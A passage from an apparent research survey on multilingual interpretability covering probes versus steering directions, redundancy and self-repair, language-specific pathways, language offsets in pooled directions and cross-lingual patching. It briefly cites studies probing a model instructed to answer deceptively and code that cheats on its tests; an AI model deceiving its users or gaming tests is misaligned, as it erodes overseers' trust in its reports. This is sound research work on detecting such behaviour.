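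Sadeghi and Becker also mapped directions from one model to another, and their method is relevant to mapping directions between languages. Suppose a linear map $M$ turns activations in A into activations in B. A steering direction $d$ is a displacement, so it becomes $Md$. A probe has to give the same score before and after the mapping, so its weights $w$ become $(M^{-1})^\top w$. The two formulas agree if $M$ is a rotation. But if $M$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering direction and (0.5, 2) as a probe. The cosine between these is 0.47. Stretching one language's space relative to the other's is therefore enough to make a correctly mapped probe a bad steering direction.

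Their experiments used separate maps fitted on neutral text. A translated probe kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while the translated difference of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things, and the count drops to 9 of 12 on a scale that corrects for probes being near their ceiling. All the cases come from the same three models. The tendency matters because a similar gap between languages could be mistaken for evidence that the model does not use the concept in the target language.

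### What a truth probe's weights pick out

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False" and took a direction at layer 20 that separates true from false statements almost perfectly. They then decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384.

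They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, well above the 0.6 expected by chance but few in absolute terms. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped:

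| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by probe alignment and how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not happen because the model was broken. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so a larger disturbance does not explain why the features high in both rankings flipped more answers.

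The paper's title overstates its results, though. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model used this direction. Tiwari and colleagues had obtained it by regressing the activations on the truth label, which yields a pattern in the sense above and may have helped. Their best set of 16 features also came from the probe, once they took into account how strongly each feature fires. The attempt to find the features that matter from the weights alone failed, because a feature can line up perfectly with a probe and hardly ever be active.

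They had excluded an ordinary logistic-regression probe because its weights were too unstable to interpret. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100% at every regularisation strength they tried, but its top 30 features at the weakest and strongest settings had an overlap of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who trains one such probe in English and another in Hindi could find different features just because the two datasets called for different regularisation.

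The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary. The method failed at the first step on a second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, because the dictionary reproduced only 26% of the probe's signal and the rest lay in the reconstruction error. No one has yet repeated the decomposition across languages. If a probe for grammatical number also mixes features that the verb depends on with features that only accompany plural subjects, the second group could keep the probe accurate in Hindi while pushing activations along its weights had little effect on the Hindi verb.

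## Parallel and language-specific pathways that hide or bypass the shared subspace

If English and Hindi encode number along different directions of one plane, removing the plane damages agreement in both languages. Removing a shared subspace may instead break only English agreement, even though a refitted probe finds Hindi number in that subspace. In that case, the model must have another way to choose the Hindi verb form.

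Let $x_1$ be the plural signal in the shared subspace, 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and let $y$ be the model's support for a plural verb. Suppose that in English $y = x_1$. Hindi could work in any of these ways:

- The verb depends only on a second copy of number, $x_2$, outside the shared subspace, so $y = x_2$.
- The verb depends on both copies and either one is enough, so $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.
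- The verb depends on $x_1$, but a later component that normally contributes nothing makes up for most of the loss when $x_1$ disappears. An example is $y = x_1 + c$ with $c = 0.8(1 - x_1)$.

Ablating $x_1$ for a plural Hindi subject leaves $y$ at 1 in the first two cases and at 0.8 in the last. A researcher who counts switched verbs would record a null result in every case. The conclusion that Hindi does not use the shared subspace is correct only if the verb depends on the second copy alone.

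### When either copy is enough

For a plural subject both copies equal 1, so $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and the cap brings $y$ down to 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either the shared copy or the second copy alone leaves $y$ unchanged, but removing both reduces it to 0, so the Hindi verb needs at least one of them. When only one is removed, the remaining copy hides the effect, as with the patches that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Someone who runs only the two single ablations might therefore reasonably conclude that the verb depends on neither copy.

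Gradient-based methods have the same problem. Attribution patching, an approximation to activation patching that takes less compute, multiplies the gradient of the output by the change in the activation. At (1, 1) the function is flat, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. Integrated gradients, a variant that takes more compute, averages the gradient along a straight line between two activations. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches the cap halfway, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and each copy gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the true joint effect of 1. But if the line moves only $x_1$ and keeps $x_2$ at 1, the score is 0 again.

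Two simple checks can reveal the problem without joint ablation. The first is to reverse the intervention. Starting from a singular subject at (0, 0), raising $x_1$ to 1 takes $y$ from 0 to 1, so the English direction turns singular Hindi verbs plural even though lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0 doesn't turn plural ones singular. The constructed English and Hindi experiment only pushed from plural to singular, so it would have missed this. The second check is to vary the strength. Pushing a plural subject by $-s$ along $x_1$ gives $y = \min(1, 2 - s)$ for $s$ up to 2, so $y$ stays at 1 until $s = 1$ and then falls to 0 at $s = 2$. Real models are smoother, and a very strong push may work for other reasons, but a flat response followed by a sudden change suggests that something was compensating for the early part of the push.

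### Self-repair in single-language models

In self-repair, a later component changes its behaviour after an ablation and restores part of what the ablation removed. Self-repair differs from having two copies because the later component contributes little or nothing on the normal run.

Researchers first clearly saw attention heads take over for ablated ones in GPT-2 small, an English model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others suppress attention to it, and a few "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Ablating the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%. Several other heads, which had contributed little before, had started to copy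 the name. The paper calls these heads backup name movers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when it had already fallen. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and would have been the obvious reason for a network to keep backups.

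Later studies found smaller and less regular effects. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues traced part of the repair in GPT-2 small to a head that lowers the score of words that earlier heads have copied too confidently. When the earlier heads are ablated, this head has nothing to lower, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the name task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They found self-repair throughout, but it usually restored only part of the head's direct effect. The amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original value. Rescaling in the final normalisation layer alone could restore up to about 30% of the direct effect.

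Normalisation can partly offset an ablation even without a dedicated backup component. Suppose the last activation is (3, 4) and the model divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If the model's support for the plural is the sum of the two coordinates, it is 1.4. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which the model divides by its length, 4, to get (0, 1). Support falls by 0.4. It would have fallen by 0.6 if the divisor had stayed at 5, so the rescaling hides a third of the ablation's effect.

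The 5% result came from a narrow task with a known group of backup heads. On ordinary text, self-repair seems too weak and irregular to turn a large effect into almost nothing. It would also have to be much stronger in one language than in another to produce an asymmetry, and none of the cross-lingual studies below measured it separately by language. Self-repair is therefore a good reason to distrust a moderate gap between languages, but it alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 80 verbs against 3.

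### Language-specific components for grammar

There is better evidence that multilingual models have separate components for some languages. Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 neurons in XGLM with the largest individual effects for each agreement construction. Most of these neurons were specific to a language, and they overlapped much less across languages than between constructions within one language.

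The top 30 are only about 0.1% of the 25,600 neurons examined in XGLM. When Mueller and colleagues changed neurons in growing groups, strongest first, the effect on simple agreement kept increasing until the group contained 16.5% of the neurons for English, 24.0% for French, 18.0% for German and 37.5% for Dutch. Two languages could therefore share thousands of moderately important neurons and still have different top 30s. A ranking by individual effect also misses redundant neurons, which may have no effect on their own. Mueller and colleagues left open how far redundancy explained the overlap they found.

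The group experiment also found the opposite kind of masking. In multilingual BERT, changing every neuron at once had an effect close to 0 on simple agreement, while changing only the best subset increased the ratio of plural to singular verb probability about 340-fold. Many of the other neurons had weak effects in the opposite direction, which together cancelled the subset's effect. An intervention on a large region can therefore fail because it changes both groups of neurons at once.

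Sometimes a component is absent in one language because that language's grammar doesn't require it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, compared past tense in English, which marks it on the verb, and in Chinese, where the verb form stays the same. They gave Qwen2-0.5B-instruct prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", with 62 verbs and their Chinese translations, and measured how often the correct verb was the top prediction.

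They first identified three attention heads in layer 21 that promote the verb to be repeated, whatever its form. Ablating these heads lowered the correct verb's rank by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese, so both languages depend on them. Ablating the feed-forward networks from layer 20 onwards reduced the share of correct top predictions from 58.06% to 17.74% in English, but only from a reported 25.08% to 24.19% in Chinese. Elsewhere the paper gives the Chinese baseline as 25.81%, which is 16 of the 62 verbs. Since 24.19% is 15 verbs, the ablation seems to have led to only one fewer correct answer.

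With a baseline of 16 correct answers, the score had little room to fall, which would normally make the null result hard to trust. The copy heads provide a positive control, because ablating them did damage performance in Chinese. The most natural explanation is that the model copies the verb the same way in both languages and adds an English-only step to inflect it. This is a real case of a component going unused in Chinese, although the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

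Two heads in layer 19 show presence without use in the same model. Their output, projected onto the vocabulary, favours both English past-tense words and Chinese verbs with *le*, a particle that marks completion. One of the heads was often active on English prompts but rarely on Chinese ones. Ablating both moved present-tense English verbs up by 83 places on average but the correct Chinese verb by only 5. The vocabulary projections alone would suggest that the model uses these heads for past events in both languages.

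Zhang and colleagues found much closer sharing where the two languages need the same operation. In BLOOM-560M, the pattern of active heads on the "Susan and Mary" task correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between that task and the past-tense task within English. Agreement in English and Hindi probably lies somewhere between these cases, since both languages inflect the verb but with different forms, and Hindi also marks gender.

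### Shared middle layers and separate routes to the output

A more general pattern would be for languages to share the middle of the network and separate near the output. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for it in models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for a model's feed-forward networks. It turns the input of each feed-forward network into a sparse set of features, then reconstructs the output of that network and of all later ones from weighted sums of these features. To measure how multilingual a feature $f$ is, they computed

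$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one active in a single language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores $\ln 2/\ln 5 = 0.43$.

In Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models, the average score rose from the early layers to the middle ones and fell towards the output. This held whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text, and in a model trained without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. In 4-layer models, all layers scored about the same. To test the late language-specific features, they set one language's features to zero and added another's. The word in the new language rose in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments.

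If a model works this way, steering number at a middle layer changes a signal that both languages share, but the change must still pass through the target language's own late components to reach the verb, and weak components could lose it. Harrasse and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German. The features that changed most were in the late layers, and they activated more strongly after training. Steering could therefore succeed at the middle layer without changing the output. Measuring the number signal at a few later layers would show where the change disappeared.

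The study's main models are small, with 68 and 178 million parameters, though the layer pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The multilingual score measures presence rather than use. The attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, keep attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on the original input, so they can't show a backup that becomes active only after an ablation.

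Larger models may depend less on the shared space. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, examined three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, to compare how probable the answers were in the question's language and in English. Gemma 2 2B and 9B favoured English answers in their middle layers, whereas Gemma 2 27B favoured answers in the question's language from layer 22 on.

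When a model favoured a language's own wording over English, it tended to be less accurate in that language and to agree less with its answers in other languages. How this relationship changes with model size depends on the benchmark. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between this preference and the transfer of correct answers from other languages weakened from −0.5 in Qwen 2.5 3B to −0.1 in the 7B model and 0.0 in the 32B model. On a commonsense test in ten languages, it was about −0.9 at every size. It seems that larger models can sometimes, but not consistently, retrieve knowledge separately in each language without loss.

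Lim and colleagues then added the average difference between English and target-language activations at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, this steering increased accuracy and brought answers closer to the English ones. It helped larger models less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B it could increase agreement with English while reducing accuracy. Separate processing would explain this, but Lim and colleagues also mention that larger models have less room to improve and that their activations may respond less well to a simple added vector. Their comparison of languages inside the network uses the logit lens, which is a readout, so it is evidence about presence. Only the steering is causal evidence, and it changed the language of processing rather than a grammatical concept. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a shared pathway found in a 2-billion-parameter model will be as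 important in a model ten times larger.

### Shared facts behind language-specific access

A model can also have shared components that one language fails to use. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. Using attribution patching, they found neurons for concepts such as "United States" that were active in several languages, and attention heads that carried information to them. Of the ten most important heads, 70% were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. For the Faris question, one of the shared heads attended to the "America" neurons in English and to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. Multiplying the activations of the "America" neurons by 10 and suppressing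 the "Canada" neurons changed the Italian answer to "Washington".

Interventions at different points in this pathway would give opposite results. Changing the country neurons works in Italian because the later steps are intact, but changing the activations that the head uses to choose between countries might do nothing, because the Italian head responds differently. Neither result alone is enough to tell whether Italian uses the shared knowledge.

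The evidence for the misrouted heads is weaker than the example suggests. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions, and average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.34% to 18.64%. Tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised it to 17.58%, about two-thirds of the gain, so most of the improvement does not depend on choosing the important heads. English also gained more than Italian (4.39 points against 2.09), which widened the gap between them. This looks more like a general improvement in answering two-step questions than a repair of Italian routing. The neuron intervention is still good evidence that the knowledge was available in Italian for that question.

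Removing knowledge from the weights tests more directly how shared and language-specific parts combine. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used facts about fictional authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, the last two in both native and romanised script. Their method identifies a small subspace of the weights that carries the facts in each language. They split these subspaces into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each language that is orthogonal to the shared part.

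Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while its other abilities stayed largely intact. Removing one language's remainder made it forget them in that language only, with a modest loss of ability. Neither part was therefore a backup for the other. If the shared part and the Hindi remainder had each been enough, for example, the model would have kept the facts in Hindi after losing either. The result fits a function such as $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is 0. An effect from ablating a language-specific part therefore does not show that the language bypasses the shared one.

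Forgetting also transferred unevenly between languages. Lizzo and Heck measure it with a p-value and count values above 0.1 as forgotten. The benchmark defines this p-value as a comparison with a model that never learned the facts, so a high value indicates forgetting. Lizzo and Heck describe it as a comparison with the original model, in which case a high value would not indicate forgetting. In Aya-23, a multilingual model, removing facts through English gave 0.248 in Spanish and 0.040 in Hindi. Removing them through Hindi gave 0.008 in English, while using romanised Hindi gave 0.134. The script therefore affects how much of the shared part a method finds, even when the language is the same. The study concerns facts in weights rather than grammar in activations, so it shows one way that shared and separate parts can combine but does not settle how agreement works.

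### What shared grammatical features leave open

The strongest evidence for shared grammar comes from Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, then trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each probe, they selected the 32 features with the largest effect on its prediction. Pairs of languages shared up to about 21 of these 32 features, an overlap of 50% when the number of shared features is divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. One feature was among the most important for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

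Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated all features that mattered in at least two languages, which reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small share of them accounted for most of the drop. The probes depended much less on features specific to one language. This makes it unlikely that Llama encodes number in entirely separate places for each language.

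These ablations show which features the probes depend on, but not which features the model uses to choose a verb. The two can differ because a probe at layer 16 cannot detect a second copy that only the later layers use. Layer 16 is the middle of the network, where Harrasse and colleagues' results predict the most sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on mostly English text. They verified that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but a dictionary learned mostly from English might still have few features that represent number only in Hindi.

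They also changed the tense, number and gender of the model's output by setting grammatical features to chosen values during translation, in experiments with English, French, German and Turkish. This is evidence that the shared features can control the output, which makes a complete bypass less likely, but another route might still keep the output correct if these features were missing. In the saturating example, raising $x_1$ works and removing it does nothing, so steering can succeed and ablation can fail in the same model if it has two sufficient copies. Boguraev and colleagues' consistent transfer for number agreement could also come from such a model.

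### Tests for redundancy and what they cost

The table gives the drop in plural support for a plural Hindi subject under the three functions at the start of this section. "Second component" means the second copy of number or, in the last column, the later component that compensates.

| Intervention | Verb depends on second copy only | Either copy suffices | Later component compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
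| Remove the shared copy | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Remove the second component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the shared copy while later components stay frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single row separates the three cases, so joint ablation is useful only when compared with both single ablations. Subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop measures how the components interact. The difference is 0 if the verb depends only on the second copy, 1 if either copy suffices and 0.8 under compensation. For the function that fits Lizzo and Heck's result, where the model needs both parts, all three drops are 1, so the difference is −1.

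The main difficulty with joint ablation is the number of combinations. XGLM's 25,600 neurons form about 328 million pairs, and a redundant set may have more than two members, so researchers need a hypothesis about where the second copy is. Large ablations also do general damage, as removing random directions did in Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiment, so researchers should compare every joint ablation with random ones of the same size. They should make this comparison in the source language too, because a joint ablation that destroys agreement in every language is little evidence about Hindi in particular.

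Freezing later components detects self-repair. The researcher runs the model normally and stores the outputs of the components after the ablation, then repeats the run with the ablation in place and those outputs fixed at their stored values. In the compensation example, $c$ stays at 0 and the full drop of 1 appears. Freezing the divisor of the final normalisation similarly shows the damage that rescaling hides.

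But freezing can also create a false null. Suppose a later head copies the number signal from the shared subspace and is the verb's only source of it. If the head is frozen at its stored value, it keeps supplying "plural" after the ablation, and the output doesn't change even though the verb depends on the signal. More damage after freezing is therefore evidence of self-repair, but less damage may just mean that the effect runs through later components. Freezing only the components suspected of compensating avoids part of this problem, but the researcher has to identify them first. The frozen run is also artificial, because the frozen components behave as if the ablation had not happened.

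Path patching determines which route carries an effect. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the key" and "the keys", and works between a sending component and a receiving one:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store the outputs of all attention heads.
2. Run the first input again with the sender's output taken from the second input and every other head fixed at its stored value. Record what the receiver would now get as its input.
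3. Run the first input once more and change only the receiver, giving it the recorded input.

Path patching measures how much a sender component affects the output through a particular route to its receivers. In a cross-lingual experiment, the sender could be the component that writes number into the shared subspace, and the receivers the late heads that affect the verb. If the route to those heads affects the output in English but not in Hindi, and a different route affects it in Hindi, then Hindi has its own pathway. A route with no effect in either direction could still be redundant with another, so path patching doesn't replace joint ablation.

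Testing every connection between heads also takes a lot of computation. A model with 24 layers of 14 heads has about 54,000 pairs of heads in different layers, so researchers usually work backwards from the output and follow only the important heads. The results depend heavily on how the paired sentences are built, and some languages don't have suitable pairs. Zhang and colleagues found this for tense in Chinese, where the present and past forms are identical. They also used a method that estimates each head's contribution without paired inputs, which tends to find larger and more generic sets of components. Hindi agreement allows minimal pairs, but forms such as *jātā* and *jāte* may split into several tokens, which makes the effect on the verb harder to measure.

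Researchers can test for a second, language-specific copy of a feature by ablating the part of its direction that lies outside the shared subspace. Let the orthonormal columns of $U$ span the shared subspace, and let $d$ be a direction for number estimated from Hindi alone. The remainder is $d - UU^\top d$. If the shared subspace is the first axis and $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the remainder is $(0, 0.8, 0)$, so the researcher ablates the second axis. If ablating the remainder damages Hindi agreement but ablating the shared subspace does not, the verb depends on the second copy. If agreement is damaged only when both are ablated, either copy is enough. If each ablation alone causes damage, Hindi seems to need both copies, as in the unlearning study.

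This test needs enough Hindi data to estimate $d$ well, and it also depends on an accurate estimate of the shared subspace. If that estimate is slightly rotated, some of the shared signal ends up in the remainder, and ablating the remainder damages Hindi by removing that shared signal. A remainder also appears when both languages use the same direction, because two noisy estimates of one direction never match exactly. Splitting the English data in half and calculating the remainder of one half's direction against the other's gives a baseline for this noise. The Hindi remainder should be clearly larger than this baseline, and ablating it should leave English agreement mostly intact.

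## Language identity mixed into a supposedly shared direction

The part of a Hindi number direction that lies outside the shared subspace may partly encode "this sentence is Hindi" rather than a second copy of number. This happens when the plural and singular examples used to estimate the direction contain different amounts of Hindi. Steering with such a direction changes language along with number, as whole-state patching between languages does.

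### Offset, concept and interaction

Write the activation for a sentence in language $\ell$ with number $y$ as a sum:

$$h = m + o_\ell + c_y + q_{\ell y} + \epsilon$$

Here $m$ is the average over all languages and both singular and plural, with equal weight for each combination. The language offset $o_\ell$ is the language's average minus $m$, and $c_y$ is the singular or plural average minus $m$. The interaction $q_{\ell y}$ is what remains of the average for one combination, such as Hindi plurals, after subtracting $m$, $o_\ell$ and $c_y$. The last term, $\epsilon$, covers everything else about the sentence.

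Any set of averages fits this formula, because the interaction is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. It becomes a claim about the model only when a researcher assumes that the interaction is small, or that the offset and the concept point in unrelated directions. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) describes a case in which the first assumption fails. Activations may vary a lot along some axis in language A and hardly at all in language B, so that B's average acts as a fixed bias along that axis. If the axis encodes number in A, it contributes to the interaction, and usually to the offset too.

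### How pooling lets the offset in

Suppose a researcher estimates a number direction from a pool of English and Hindi sentences, half of them plural. English sentences make up 80% of the plural examples and 20% of the singular ones. English sentences average 5 on the language axis and Hindi sentences average −5, a gap of 10. Plurals average 1 on the orthogonal number axis and singulars average −1, a gap of 2.

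The plural examples then average $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 3$ on the language axis, and the singular ones average −3. The pooled difference of means is 2 units on the number axis and 6 on the language axis. Its squared length is $4 + 36 = 40$, and language accounts for 90% of that.

English plurals and singulars have the same offset, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it and leaves (2, 0). The same subtraction in Hindi also gives (2, 0). Averaging the two differences recovers the number direction exactly.

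Even a modest imbalance can add a substantial language part to the pooled difference. This part is 10 times the gap between the English shares of the two classes. With shares of 60% and 40%, it is 2 units and accounts for half of the pooled difference's squared length. With 55% and 45%, it is 1 unit and accounts for 20%. Imbalances of this size can easily arise by accident, for instance when a study keeps only single-token verbs and this filter discards more Hindi plurals than Hindi singulars.

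Other estimators let in different amounts of language. For the table, the noise has a variance of 1 on each axis.

| Estimate from the 80/20 pool | Direction (number, language) | Language share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 6) | 90% |
| First principal component | (0.12, 0.99) | 98.5% |
| Noise-adjusted probe, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ | (2, 0.35) | 3% |
| Difference of means, minus its part along the estimated language direction | (1.26, −0.15) | 1.4% |
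| Difference of means after centring each language | (1.28, 0) | 0% |
| Average of within-language differences | (2, 0) | 0% |

The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, which here reflects almost only language identity. This would be true even if the sample were perfectly balanced.

The noise-adjusted probe gives the language axis only a small weight, because the pooled within-class covariance includes the large spread between languages and the formula discounts that axis. But the languages are so far apart that this small weight still matters. Moving from Hindi to English raises the probe's score by 3.5, while moving from singular to plural raises it by 4. The probe labels 97% of Hindi singulars correctly but only 55% of Hindi plurals. On a test set with the same 80/20 imbalance, its accuracy is 88%, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only number, so the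 usual held-out test would not reveal the problem.

English has more plurals in this sample, so the measured difference between the two language means includes some grammatical number. Projecting out this language direction therefore leaves a small error. Centring, which subtracts each language's own mean, gives the right direction but shrinks it from 2 to 1.28 because of the same imbalance. Both repairs work well here partly because the example puts language on a single axis.

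*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) found the same kind of confound in real activations. In three multilingual models processing African-language text, differences between languages accounted for 48 to 58% of the variance in a measure of how widely activations spread. Pooling the languages mixes such a measure's relation to language with its relation to anything else.

### One-way failure from a mixed direction

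Steering with the mixed direction can succeed in one language and fail in the other. Suppose the model writes English when the language coordinate is positive and Hindi when it is negative. Adding (2, 6) to an English singular subject at (−1, 5) gives (1, 11), so the verb becomes plural and stays English. Adding the same vector to a Hindi singular subject at (−1, −5) gives (1, 1), which is plural but on the English side of the boundary, so the model may continue with *are*. A researcher who counts switches from *jātā* to *jāte* would then record a failure.

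Steering in the opposite direction reverses the result. Subtracting (2, 6) takes a Hindi plural at (1, −5) to (−1, −11), which is singular and still Hindi. An English plural at (1, 5) ends up at (−1, −1), on the Hindi side. If the language that fails changes with the sign of the push, the direction probably contains a language offset. (The coordinates 11 and −11 are also far from any real sentence, which is a problem in its own right.)

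If the researcher instead fixes the length of the push at 2, the mixed direction moves number by only 0.63 units, too little to switch the verb in either language. The experiment then seems to show that the model doesn't use the number information in either language.

A direction estimated from English alone, like the probe in the constructed English and Hindi experiment, does not contain the pooled offset. But if a researcher uses distributed alignment search to train a two-dimensional subspace on English pairs, that subspace can still include the language axis. Base and donor have the same offset, so swapping the language axis has no effect, and training does not penalise a subspace that includes it. If the subspace does include it, copying the subspace from an English donor into a Hindi sentence moves the language coordinate by 10.

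### Why balanced data do not remove the interaction

Balancing the data works for the offset because the offset is the same for plurals and singulars of one language. The interaction differs between them, so it stays in the difference:

$$\bar h_{\ell,\text{pl}} - \bar h_{\ell,\text{sg}} = (c_\text{pl} - c_\text{sg}) + (q_{\ell,\text{pl}} - q_{\ell,\text{sg}})$$

More data from the same language make the estimate of this sum more precise but do not remove the interaction. Averaging over all the languages cancels the interaction, which by definition sums to zero across them. The averaged direction is then right for the average language but may be wrong for every individual language.

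Suppose the example has a third axis, and the plural-minus-singular difference is (2, 0, 1.5) in English and (2, 0, −1.5) in Hindi. Suppose also that the English verb depends on the first coordinate plus the third, and the Hindi verb on the first minus the third. Pushing a Hindi sentence along the Hindi difference then has an effect of 3.5. The averaged direction, (2, 0, 0), has an effect of 2, and the English difference has an effect of 0.5, a seventh as much as the Hindi difference. Transfer is weak even though the sample is balanced and none of the directions contains an offset. The rotated plane described earlier is an extreme case, in which the interaction makes up half of the squared length of each language's number difference.

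The size of the interaction between language and a grammatical concept in real models is still unknown. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It decomposes language models' hidden states in the same way, but with words and word classes instead of languages and number. The word accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation, the class for 1 to 3%, their interaction for 2 to 8%, and the context for the rest. So a small interaction can still be larger than the effect of the class. The interaction also overlapped with the word and class directions 3.5 to 11.2 times as much as chance would predict, so projecting out the main effects would remove only part of it. If language and number behave similarly, their interaction may be comparable in size to the number signal, but this is only an analogy.

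### Whole-state patching copies the language too

Balanced data cannot help with whole-state patching, because the patch always includes the donor's language offset and interaction. Replacing the state of a Hindi singular subject at (−1, −5) with that of an English plural at (1, 5) changes the number coordinate by 2 and the language coordinate by 10.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, showed how the outcome depends on the layer. They gave Llama 2 7B word-translation prompts with five worked examples. The donor prompt asked for the word for "book" from German into Italian, and the base prompt asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts:

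- At layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian, so the patch had replaced only the output language.
- From layer 16 or 17 on, it answered "book" in Italian, so the patch had replaced both.

In this experiment the model never answered "book" in Chinese. Someone who looked only for that answer would have recorded a failure at every layer, even though the patch transferred the concept in the second half of the network.

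To change the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced its activation at the chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave a high probability to "book" in Chinese when the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to 15. They also averaged the donor activations for "book" over five pairs of input and output languages. If an activation is $z_C + z_\ell$, a concept part plus a language part, the average is

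$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i},$$

which keeps the concept and blurs the language. If each language had its own entangled version of the concept, the average should be an unusable mixture. Averaging actually raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts within one language pair did not, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages and not merely from reducing noise. The improvement also appeared in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B.

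This is good evidence that languages share part of the concept's representation, but weaker evidence against an interaction between concept and language. Averaging over languages also largely cancels any interaction, and a correct translation requires only that the shared part is sufficient. The concepts tested were also simple, and a grammatical distinction that languages mark differently may not separate as cleanly into shared and language-specific parts.

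The order in which a model encodes language and content depends on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that in factual recall, the last token encodes the relation, such as "capital of", before the output language. Patching the same layer may therefore change only content in one task and only language in another.

### A patch that succeeds by switching the language

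A change of language can also look like an improvement. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose texts that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the last-token activation from the successful run into the failing one, and compared this with copying an activation from an unrelated sentence.

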